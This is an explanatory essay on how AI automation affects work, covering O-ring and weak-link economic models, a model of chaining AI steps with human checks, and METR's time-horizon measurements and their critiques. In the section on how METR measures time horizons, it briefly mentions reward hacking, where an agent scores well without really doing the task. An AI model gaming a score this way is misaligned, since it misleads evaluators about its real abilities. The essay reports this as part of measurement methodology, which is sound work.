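Economists who think about work in this way often start from the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. The newsletter post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by aleximas, explains that the model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output is the quality of every step multiplied together, so one very bad step can ruin otherwise excellent work.

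Suppose the sales report takes five steps, and each preserves 90% of the report's possible value. The finished report then has 0.9⁵, or 59%, of that value. The chance of getting every step right is calculated the same way, but here a step can also be mediocre, not just right or wrong.

The model also implies that improving one step adds more value when the other steps are done well. If the first four steps are at 90%, raising the last from 90% to 100% adds almost seven percentage points to the report's value. If the first four are at 50%, the same improvement adds less than one point. The economist David Autor, whom *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, applied this to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

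The same logic affects which workers firms put together. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses a version of the model in which a firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs. Two workers with outputs of 0.9 and two with outputs of 0.6 produce 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 if each works with an equal, but only 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 in mixed pairs. Weak AI likewise reduces output most in a project where everything else is good.

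### The human steps that remain

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. Output is therefore (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. If a machine takes over *k* tasks at a fixed quality *θ*, the worker can spend all the hours on the other *n* − *k*, and output becomes

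*θ*ᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an analyst spends eight hours on each of five tasks, and eight hours of work gives a quality of 1. Output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. AI then takes over one task at a quality of 0.6. The analyst now has ten hours for each of the other four, which raises their quality to 1.25, and output rises to 0.6 × 1.25⁴ = 1.46. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time to the remaining tasks the "focus" mechanism. In this example, automation raises output as long as AI does the task at least 41% as well as the analyst did.

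The size of this effect depends on quality continuing to rise in proportion to time. That may be roughly true of understanding what the director wants, but a clean table doesn't become 25% cleaner with two more hours of work. If the analyst were already doing the four remaining tasks as well as possible, handing the fifth to AI at 0.6 quality would cut output by 40%.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. An analyst with half of the job exposed may become more valuable at the other half. Gans's essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* opens with a similar point that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in May 2026. Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to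 understand what a client is trying to achieve.

Higher value per worker doesn't guarantee more employment. In an example from aleximas, ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, even at a lower price, the firm needs only one worker. Similarly, if reports cost less to produce, a sales department could order one every week, or it could employ fewer analysts to write the same four a year.

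The number of tasks in a job matters too. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that only a person can do, the firm spends the money and still needs the worker. If it is the last such task, the firm saves the whole salary. By the post's reasoning, truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, are therefore more at risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A commenter infers that office workers could become steadily more valuable until AI is close to doing their last few tasks, and then lose their jobs suddenly.

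### Weak links

In the O-ring model, a large enough improvement in some steps can make up for poor quality in the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume something stricter about the whole economy. They treat tasks as "weak links", which means that output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. Their formula is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

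where *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. They set σ below 1. If it is 0.5, output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/*Y*ᵢ. Five tasks at a level of 10 each then give an output of 2. If AI raises four of them to 100, output rises to 7.1. Even with an infinite amount of those four, it rises only to 10, because people still do the fifth at the old pace.

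For the sales report, the fifth task might be agreeing with finance on what counts as revenue. An agent that cuts the analysis from two days to two minutes saves only two days if reaching that agreement still takes three weeks. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about computers. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

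In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, annual growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are speculative, as Jones and Tonetti say. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in the past, and they call this a "heroic measurement". The simulations show how much growth depends on the last tasks, but not that AI will be slow to reach them, because Jones and Tonetti took the pace of automation from history.

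### Giving AI a run of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues model how a firm decides which steps (most economists would call them tasks) to give to AI. They assume that a product requires every step, in a fixed order, and that the firm wants to use as little human time as possible.

A firm can have a step done in three ways:

- *Manual*: a person does it without AI.
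- *Augmented*: AI does it, and a person checks the result.
- *Automated*: AI does it and passes the result straight to its next step, with no check in between.

Automated steps exist only within an *AI chain*, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last one. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. An AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four. For a chain from step *l* to step *r*, the expected human time is therefore

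*t*ᵣ / (*q*ₗ × … × *q*ᵣ)

where *t*ᵣ is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each *q* is the AI's chance of getting that step right. An augmented step is a chain of length one. Making a chain longer lowers its chance of success but adds no further checks.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The following numbers are invented.

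| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the question | 2 hours | 1 hour | 10% | 10 hours |
| Fetch the data | 3 hours | 1 hour | 90% | 1.1 hours |
| Build the analysis | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 59% | 2.5 hours |
| Draft the report | 5 hours | 1 hour | 90% | 1.1 hours |
| Present the findings | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10% | 10 hours |

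Without AI, the project takes 13 hours. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives the data and the draft to AI and leaves the rest to the data scientist, which brings the total to 7.2 hours. The data scientist keeps the analysis because it takes two hours by hand and would take two and a half with AI.

But the firm can do better by giving AI all three middle steps as a chain. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.59 × 0.9, or 48%, so the data scientist spends 1 / 0.48 = 2.1 hours on them, and the whole project takes 5.1 hours. The analysis now goes to AI although a person is better at it. Keeping it with the data scientist would require two hours of work and a separate check of the data, which would take longer than the extra failed attempts.

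The saving depends on Demirer and colleagues' assumption that checking a report takes the same time whether AI wrote only the text or also did the analysis behind it. They note that their argument still holds if each added step makes checking take longer, as long as the extra time is less than the step would take on its own. In the example, however, the margin isn't large. If the data scientist needs two hours to check a report based on data and analysis that nobody has seen, the three steps take 4.2 hours, about the same as without the chain.

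#### Why gains come in jumps

Demirer and colleagues write the AI's chance of success at a step as *q* = α^*d*, where α is the general quality of the AI and *d* is how hard the step is for it. In the example above, α is 0.9, and *d* is 1 for the data and the draft and 5 for the analysis. The next table shows how the time for these three steps changes as AI improves.

| AI quality (α) | Analysis by hand, AI for the rest | All three as a chain | Time saved by the last improvement |
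|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | **4.9 hours** | 12.1 hours | |
| 0.75 | **4.7 hours** | 7.5 hours | 0.2 hours |
| 0.80 | **4.5 hours** | 4.8 hours | 0.2 hours |
| 0.85 | 4.4 hours | **3.1 hours** | 1.4 hours |
| 0.90 | 4.2 hours | **2.1 hours** | 1.0 hours |
| 0.95 | 4.1 hours | **1.4 hours** | 0.7 hours |

Up to 0.80, better AI saves a little time on the same two steps. At about 0.81, the chain becomes the cheaper arrangement, and each further improvement reduces the risk of failure at three steps. A firm that judged AI by its savings between 0.70 and 0.80 would greatly underestimate the next improvement. Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, says in Burnham's article *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches such a threshold.

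#### Why the order of steps matters

AI saves more time when the steps it does well are next to each other. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a step takes eight hours by hand, checking AI's work on it takes six, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Using AI for this step alone takes 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 hours on average, so a person should do it. If AI does two such steps in a row and a person checks only the final result, the two take 6 / 0.49 = 12.2 hours on average, against 16 by hand. If a step that AI does badly comes between the same two steps, the firm uses no AI at all.

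Burnham reports a comparison between teachers and tutors. Both explain material to students, but a teacher prepares much of it in advance, which leaves a long stretch of work that AI could do. A tutor has to respond to the student every few minutes. Two jobs with the same exposure score can therefore gain very different amounts from AI.

Over a longer period, firms can also change how they group tasks into jobs. Demirer and colleagues model the cost of a job as the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes, including time for handing work to the next person. Narrow jobs save money because firms don't pay an expert's wage for simple work. But they need more hand-offs, which is why a professor wipes the board instead of calling someone in. AI reduces the skill and time that many tasks need, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it also makes hand-offs cheaper, which favours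 narrow jobs. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

The model also assumes a fixed list of steps, so it can't account for a question from the director that sends the analyst back to the raw data. It therefore fits routine processes such as paying invoices better than projects whose steps become clear only along the way. Rearranging a project reduces the number of steps AI must get right in a row, but each chain of steps is still a small piece of end-to-end work that AI must complete reliably.

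### Evidence from how people use AI

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions with two datasets. One covers the tasks in 872 O\*NET occupations. They took each task's exposure to AI from Eloundou and colleagues, and used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to determine whether people actually use AI for it. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put the tasks in order.

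The other set consists of business processes that practitioners documented for the American Productivity & Quality Center, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups. Demirer and colleagues looked for the O\*NET task with the most similar wording to each step and gave the step that task's labels if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had such a match, and the researchers counted the rest as unexposed and done by hand.

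| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | Documented business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in 1,000 random reorderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 in random order |
| A step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do | 11 percentage points more likely per adjacent AI step; 4 to 6 points after controls | Too few similar steps to test |
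| Firms use less AI where exposed steps are scattered | No detectable effect | Clear negative effect |

The researchers tested the prediction about neighbours by comparing similar tasks in different occupations. Their controls account for some occupations and kinds of work being better suited to AI overall. An effect of 4 to 6 points is substantial, since people used AI for only 13% of O\*NET tasks. With these controls, steps two places away made almost no difference, which makes sense if most runs are only one or two steps long.

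To test the prediction about scattering, they compared workflows with the same share of exposed steps. In the business processes, when these steps were one standard deviation more scattered, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. An earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), also reported such an effect across occupations, but the October 2026 version no longer finds one there. The size of the effect in the business processes varies a good deal with how similar the wording must be to count as a match, but the effect was negative at all eleven cut-offs they tried.

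The order that GPT-5-mini produced is an obvious weakness. A language model may put tasks next to each other because they are about the same subject, and tasks on the same subject tend to be similarly easy for AI. That alone would create runs of AI tasks and make it look as if a task's neighbours affect whether AI does it. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts, which gave broadly similar orders and the same conclusions. When they shuffled the steps of 345 documented processes, the model put 70% of adjacent pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested it on eight computer logs covering 215,715 cases of real work, such as collecting traffic fines and treating sepsis. It got 79% of all pairs right but only 68% of adjacent ones.

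The model often recovers the real order, but it gets almost a third of adjacent pairs wrong, and the tests depend mostly on adjacent tasks. Random mistakes would hide a real pattern more often than create a false one. Grouping by subject is more worrying. The business processes avoid this problem because people wrote down the order of the steps, and AI steps still come in runs there. But the labels for these steps depend on wording, so neighbouring steps may get the same label just because their descriptions are similar.

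Neither data set records whether anyone handed AI several steps and checked only the last. A worker who asks Claude to clean some data, reads the result and then asks for a chart would produce the same pattern as a chain. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The tests support the idea that AI use clusters within workflows, but they provide little evidence about whether it does so because chaining reduces the number of checks.

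### Checking without doing

In this view, the person mainly decides whether the AI's work is good enough. Demirer and colleagues wrote in their earlier draft that, with very capable AI, the human role "shrinks to asking and judging". The obvious objection is that someone who only checks the work may check it badly.

Their formula leaves this out because it assumes that the checker accepts every good result and rejects every bad one. Suppose the data scientist catches only 90% of bad reports. The chain produces a good report 48% of the time, so about 10% of the reports that the data scientist accepts are wrong. If the data scientist had done the analysis without mistakes and checked the data and the draft separately, with the same catch rate, about 2% would be wrong. The chain saves two hours per report but lets through more than four times as many bad ones.

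Poor checking can look efficient to a firm that measures only hours. At a catch rate of 90%, the data scientist spends 1.9 hours on the three steps instead of 2.1, because some bad reports no longer go back for another attempt. At 80%, the time falls to 1.7 hours, but 18% of accepted reports are wrong.

Checkers may miss more errors when AI has done a long run of steps. A report that counts refunds twice can still read well. The analyst who cleaned the data would know that the northern office books its refunds late, but a checker who sees only the finished report has little reason to suspect an error. Newman's point about knowledge that people pick up while doing the work therefore applies to checkers too. Automatic checks may catch some of these errors, but someone has to know what to check for.

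Workers' skills may also fade over time. In the long-run version of the model, a chain requires only the skill to check its last step, and the firm stops paying for any skill that the automated steps used to need. If checking a report well depends on having written reports, the firm would gradually lose the people who can check them. This would affect new analysts most, since they might never learn to do the steps.

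Demirer and colleagues treat checking as a skill that can exist separately from doing. In their earlier draft, they cite the music producer Rick Rubin, who claims no technical ability and is paid for his confident taste. A song can be judged on its own, since a listener can hear whether it works. A director can similarly judge whether a report is clear and answers the question, but errors in its figures may not be visible on the page.

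A firm could preserve the skill by having its analysts do some projects without AI. In the example, doing one report in ten this way would raise the average time from 5.1 hours to 5.9, still less than half of the original 13. If that much practice is enough, the firm loses little time. But the benefit comes years later, and partly to other firms if the analysts change jobs, so many firms may not bother.

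## How success falls as tasks get longer

These views differ partly on questions of fact: how fast AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, whether checking and retrying can stop errors from carrying over to later steps, how often agents finish whole office projects in researchers' tests, and how much work they finish without help in real companies.

Researchers have the most data on length, because METR has measured its effect since 2025.

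### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

To find an AI's time horizon, METR first times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, so if one tester needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks, for example because too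 few people had succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then has an agent attempt every task six times, and a program scores each run. People check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score without really doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to mathematics problems. The curve has the form

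log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, and doubling the length of a task always multiplies these odds by the same factor.

For example, if an AI has a two-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, its odds are even at two hours, 1 to 2 at four hours (a 33% chance) and 1 to 4 at eight hours (20%). At 30 minutes, its odds are 4 to 1 (80%), so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

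A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can replace two hours of an employee's day, because METR's human testers start each task without any background on it. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An analyst who already knows a company's sales database would work faster than they do.

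METR also restricts what counts as one task. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a firm could give the problems to 1,000 people. Searching a ten-million-word document for particular facts can be divided in the same way, so it isn't a long task either. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

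By this standard, the quarterly sales report is one long task, because the analyst needs to know how the data was cleaned and what the analysis assumed to answer the director's question about returns. But METR's rule excludes the difficulty of getting a large number of answers all right. If a firm needs 1,000 correct answers, an AI that is 99.9% reliable on each would get them all right only 37% of the time, and a time horizon wouldn't reflect this. Tests of long mechanical work measure it separately.

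### From one hour to more than sixteen

In March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour. Models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took people over four hours. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which is roughly what one would expect if errors compound from step to step.

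In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This changed many models' estimated horizons. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates rose for new models and fell for old ones, growth looked faster, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The confidence intervals overlap, but a forecaster who extends the trend for several years would get quite different dates from the two suites.

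METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. In January, Ajeya Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

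This ceiling comes from the tasks used in the test rather than from the models. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding tasks the model can do and longer ones it can't. When a model solves most of the long tasks too, the results are consistent with almost any high horizon.

METR's next suite appeared on 20 November, with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models remain weaker where a task calls for judgement. On this suite, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

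### Ord's constant-hazard model

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's original results, a constant hazard rate. Under this assumption, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern, since an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on its age.

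If the chance of surviving one minute is *s*, the chance of surviving *t* minutes is *s*ᵗ, just as the chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. The 50% horizon *h* is the length at which *s*ʰ = 0.5. Substituting this gives

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The success rate therefore halves each time a task gets longer by one horizon length. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks.

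The model also fixes every other horizon. An agent succeeds 80% of the time when 0.5^(*t*/*h*) = 0.8, so

*t* = *h* × log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32*h*

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord's model fits the broad results from March 2025 well. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, it predicts 95% success on four-minute tasks and 6% on four-hour tasks.

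It fits later models less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's estimates at both success rates for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimates about 12 hours at the lower success rate and about 70 minutes at the higher one.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon as a share of its 50% horizon |
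|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 10 min | 10% |

All four ratios are well below a third. METR's choice of curve probably isn't the reason, because a logistic curve fitted to results that followed Ord's model would still put the 80% horizon at roughly a third of the 50% horizon. The downward trend in the ratio is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's data are easier to predict if every model's curve has the same steepness, which would make the ratio the same for every model. The differences between the four ratios may then be mostly noise, though that wouldn't bring any of the ratios close to a third.

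#### What this means for long tasks

If two AIs have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower 80% horizon does worse on short tasks, but its success rate falls more slowly beyond the 50% horizon. The next table compares Ord's model with the logistic curve that passes through both of METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Length of task | Ord's model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
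| 70 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 80 hours | 1% | 24% |

The choice of curve matters a great deal for projects. Under Ord's model, an agent would almost never finish an 80-hour task, such as a two-week sales report, while under METR's curve it would finish about one time in four. Both figures are extrapolations, since the suite's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and a sales report is not a self-contained programming task.

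The curve is also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the argument that errors multiply. An eight-hour task takes as long as 48 ten-minute tasks. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 7% chance of failing each ten-minute piece, it would complete all 48 only 3% of the time. METR's curve puts its success rate on eight-hour tasks at 56%. Either the agent repairs many of its mistakes, or its failures on short tasks come mainly from a few it can't do, which most long tasks don't include.

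Gary Marcus objected that nobody had published time horizons for 95% or 99% success. METR replied that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Estimates also vary widely with the curve used. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about ten minutes, and the logistic curve puts it at about 19 seconds. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to those at lower reliability. That would help firms that hope to use agents without checking their work, but the current length of the high-reliability horizons would still be uncertain.

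### Bad luck or the wrong task

METR's repeated runs help explain why Ord's model goes wrong. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 had faced the same risk of failure per minute on all these tasks, such uniform results would have been rare. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run gets six successes or six failures in a row only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's failures in this range therefore depended much more on the task than on chance.

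Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs at a task had the same outcome. If runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for every task, the figure would be about 60%. It would be that high mostly because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given system.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can flatten the overall curve even if Ord is right about each task separately. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, or 22% of that, as with o3. At 16 hours it would still succeed 25% of the time, because it can do half of the easier tasks. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into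 a task, even though the risk stays constant within each task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that this problem is general. A time-horizon curve compares different tasks, so it can't show how risk changes during a single task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate such changes from differences between tasks, and the paper reanalyses about 65,000 of METR's runs this way. Its conclusions still depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Nguyen and Fithian preferred to let this variation change with task length.

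Under Ord's model, a firm's agent might get a report right one quarter and fail at it the next, because every long project carries a chance of failure. If most failures instead come from particular tasks, the firm can find out which projects the agent handles and keep giving it those.

However, this doesn't make agents any better at projects they haven't tried. Suppose a project has five unrelated tasks, each as hard for GPT-5 as the ones in METR's comparison. GPT-5 has about an even chance of passing each task, so it would complete all five about 3% of the time, whether it fails because of bad luck or inability. It would do better only if the tasks were alike, because an agent that could do one could usually do the others.

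### How people's success falls

People also fail at long tasks more often than at short ones. A time horizon doesn't reflect these failures, because METR bases its human times only on successful attempts. If agents succeed at 50% of 12-hour tasks, they have nearly caught up with human testers who succeed at 60%, but are still far behind testers who succeed at 95%.

Ord found that the success rates of METR's human testers fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. He suggested that this may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. That would fit the earlier example in which a person and an AI are equally good at single steps but the person catches more slips.

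The human data only weakly support this. Testers differ in skill, and mixing strong and weak testers flattens the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does. Some testers may also have given up on long tasks they could have finished, which would make people look worse at long work than they are. Recent agents' success also falls more slowly than Ord's model predicts, so a slow decline no longer distinguishes people from agents. Researchers would need to compare people and agents on the same long tasks, with several attempts by each, and record how often each found and fixed a mistake.

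### Objections to the scale

Nathan Witkin thinks METR's figures show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. In *Against the METR graph*, he criticises both METR's tasks and the times it gives for people to complete them.

METR lists ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the setting changes only when the agent changes it. METR scores tasks for *messiness* on sixteen such factors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the average score as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

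That figure is now old, since the best model in the study had a horizon of only about an hour. But the objection matters for office projects. A sales report depends on a colleague in finance, a director who may change the question and figures that arrive late, so it would score well above the average METR task. An agent's time horizon is therefore probably longer on METR's suite than on such reports, by an unknown factor. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

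Witkin also suspects that some of the answers were in the models' training data. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's suite, have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 HCAST task families in the original suite. In 11 of them the tasks had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. A model that had memorised such solutions would appear more capable than it is. If newer models have memorised more of them, growth would also appear faster than it is.

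Witkin's strongest complaint is about the testers. METR found many of them through its employees' professional networks, and the original suite had times from only about three successful human attempts per HCAST task. METR also paid testers by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded them for working slowly.

The pay scheme also included bonuses, which makes it less perverse than this suggests. A tester who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on the task. The fastest tester got a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. For someone on $75 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average, finishing fastest was worth an extra $300, as much as working four more hours. METR thinks this pushed the times towards a lower bound on human time, and leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter. The testers' lack of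 background makes tasks look longer. It isn't obvious which of these effects is largest.

Even a large error of this kind may not matter much for the questions about projects. If every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would really be half as long, a difference of less than four months of progress at the latest pace. The doubling time and the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons would stay the same. Random errors in the human times flatten the curve, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives examples in which they distort its shape by only about 6% or 11%, too little to explain the low ratios. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and it is a real possibility because METR estimated the human times for most of its longest tasks instead of measuring them.

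### Whether each doubling is equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a *spline*, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. Their model gives each task a difficulty and each AI an ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. To check the model, they repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest.

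The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new model predicted results somewhat better than METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the gain was for systems from the GPT-4 period with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and estimates for the strongest systems barely changed.

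Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that METR's figures closely match a general score for AI ability that doesn't use the spline to translate ability into human time. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress even if "hours" is a slightly misleading label.

The flat stretch is more troubling for forecasts. Tasks of several weeks could be hardly any harder for AI than tasks of several days, as people who think the same skills suffice at every length would expect. A small improvement would then extend horizons from days to weeks. Or difficulty could rise steeply once a task becomes too large for one agent to keep track of, and horizons would then grow more slowly even if models kept improving as fast as before. Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks may not follow the pattern of current ones. Steve Newman's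 extrapolation to projects of 100 person-years depends on that pattern continuing.

### Ordinary office writing

Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, it found only a weak correlation between how long people took and whether AI succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian report that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a much larger study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

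*MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) describes a study that gave 41 language models more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's lists. People with experience in each occupation scored the results from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits, and 9 meant superior work. In late 2025, models scored at least 7 on about 65% of tasks. Success rates were lower for legal and IT work than for the text-based parts of construction and maintenance. When the required score was 9, success rates never exceeded 50%.

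In this study, AI models didn't fail much more often on tasks that take a worker several hours than on tasks that take a few minutes. Ord's model predicts a much steeper decline, with success halving for every added horizon length. The study's result is good evidence against the idea that AI faces a fixed risk of failure for each minute of human work, whatever the work is.

But the MIT results are weaker evidence that AI can handle long chains of dependent steps. A memo may take a person three hours because there is a lot to read and write, which a language model does very quickly. In debugging, much of the time goes into trying something, seeing it fail and working out what to try next. METR chose long tasks that resemble debugging in this way, so the time a person needs is a better guide to the number of dependent steps in those tasks than in memos. The MIT tasks also came one at a time,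 with no colleague to wait for and no earlier work to build on.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that success rates have been rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, and that most models will reach 80% to 95% by 2029 if minimally sufficient work counts as a success. For single documents, that would be close to what many managers expect from their staff. A project that needs five such documents, each relying on the one before, is harder to complete. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them, a model that succeeds at 65% of the documents would complete 12% of such projects, and one that succeeds at 95% would complete 77%.

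## Whether checking and retrying can make a long chain reliable

The figures for five dependent documents, 12% and 77%, apply only if nobody corrects a bad document before the next one builds on it. An agent could check each document, throw out the bad ones and try again. How much this helps depends on how errors arise in a long chain and how reliably people or software can recognise them.

### Long work with the plan supplied

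Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long language models can keep following instructions when they don't have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

Most models got the first addition right almost every time. But even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

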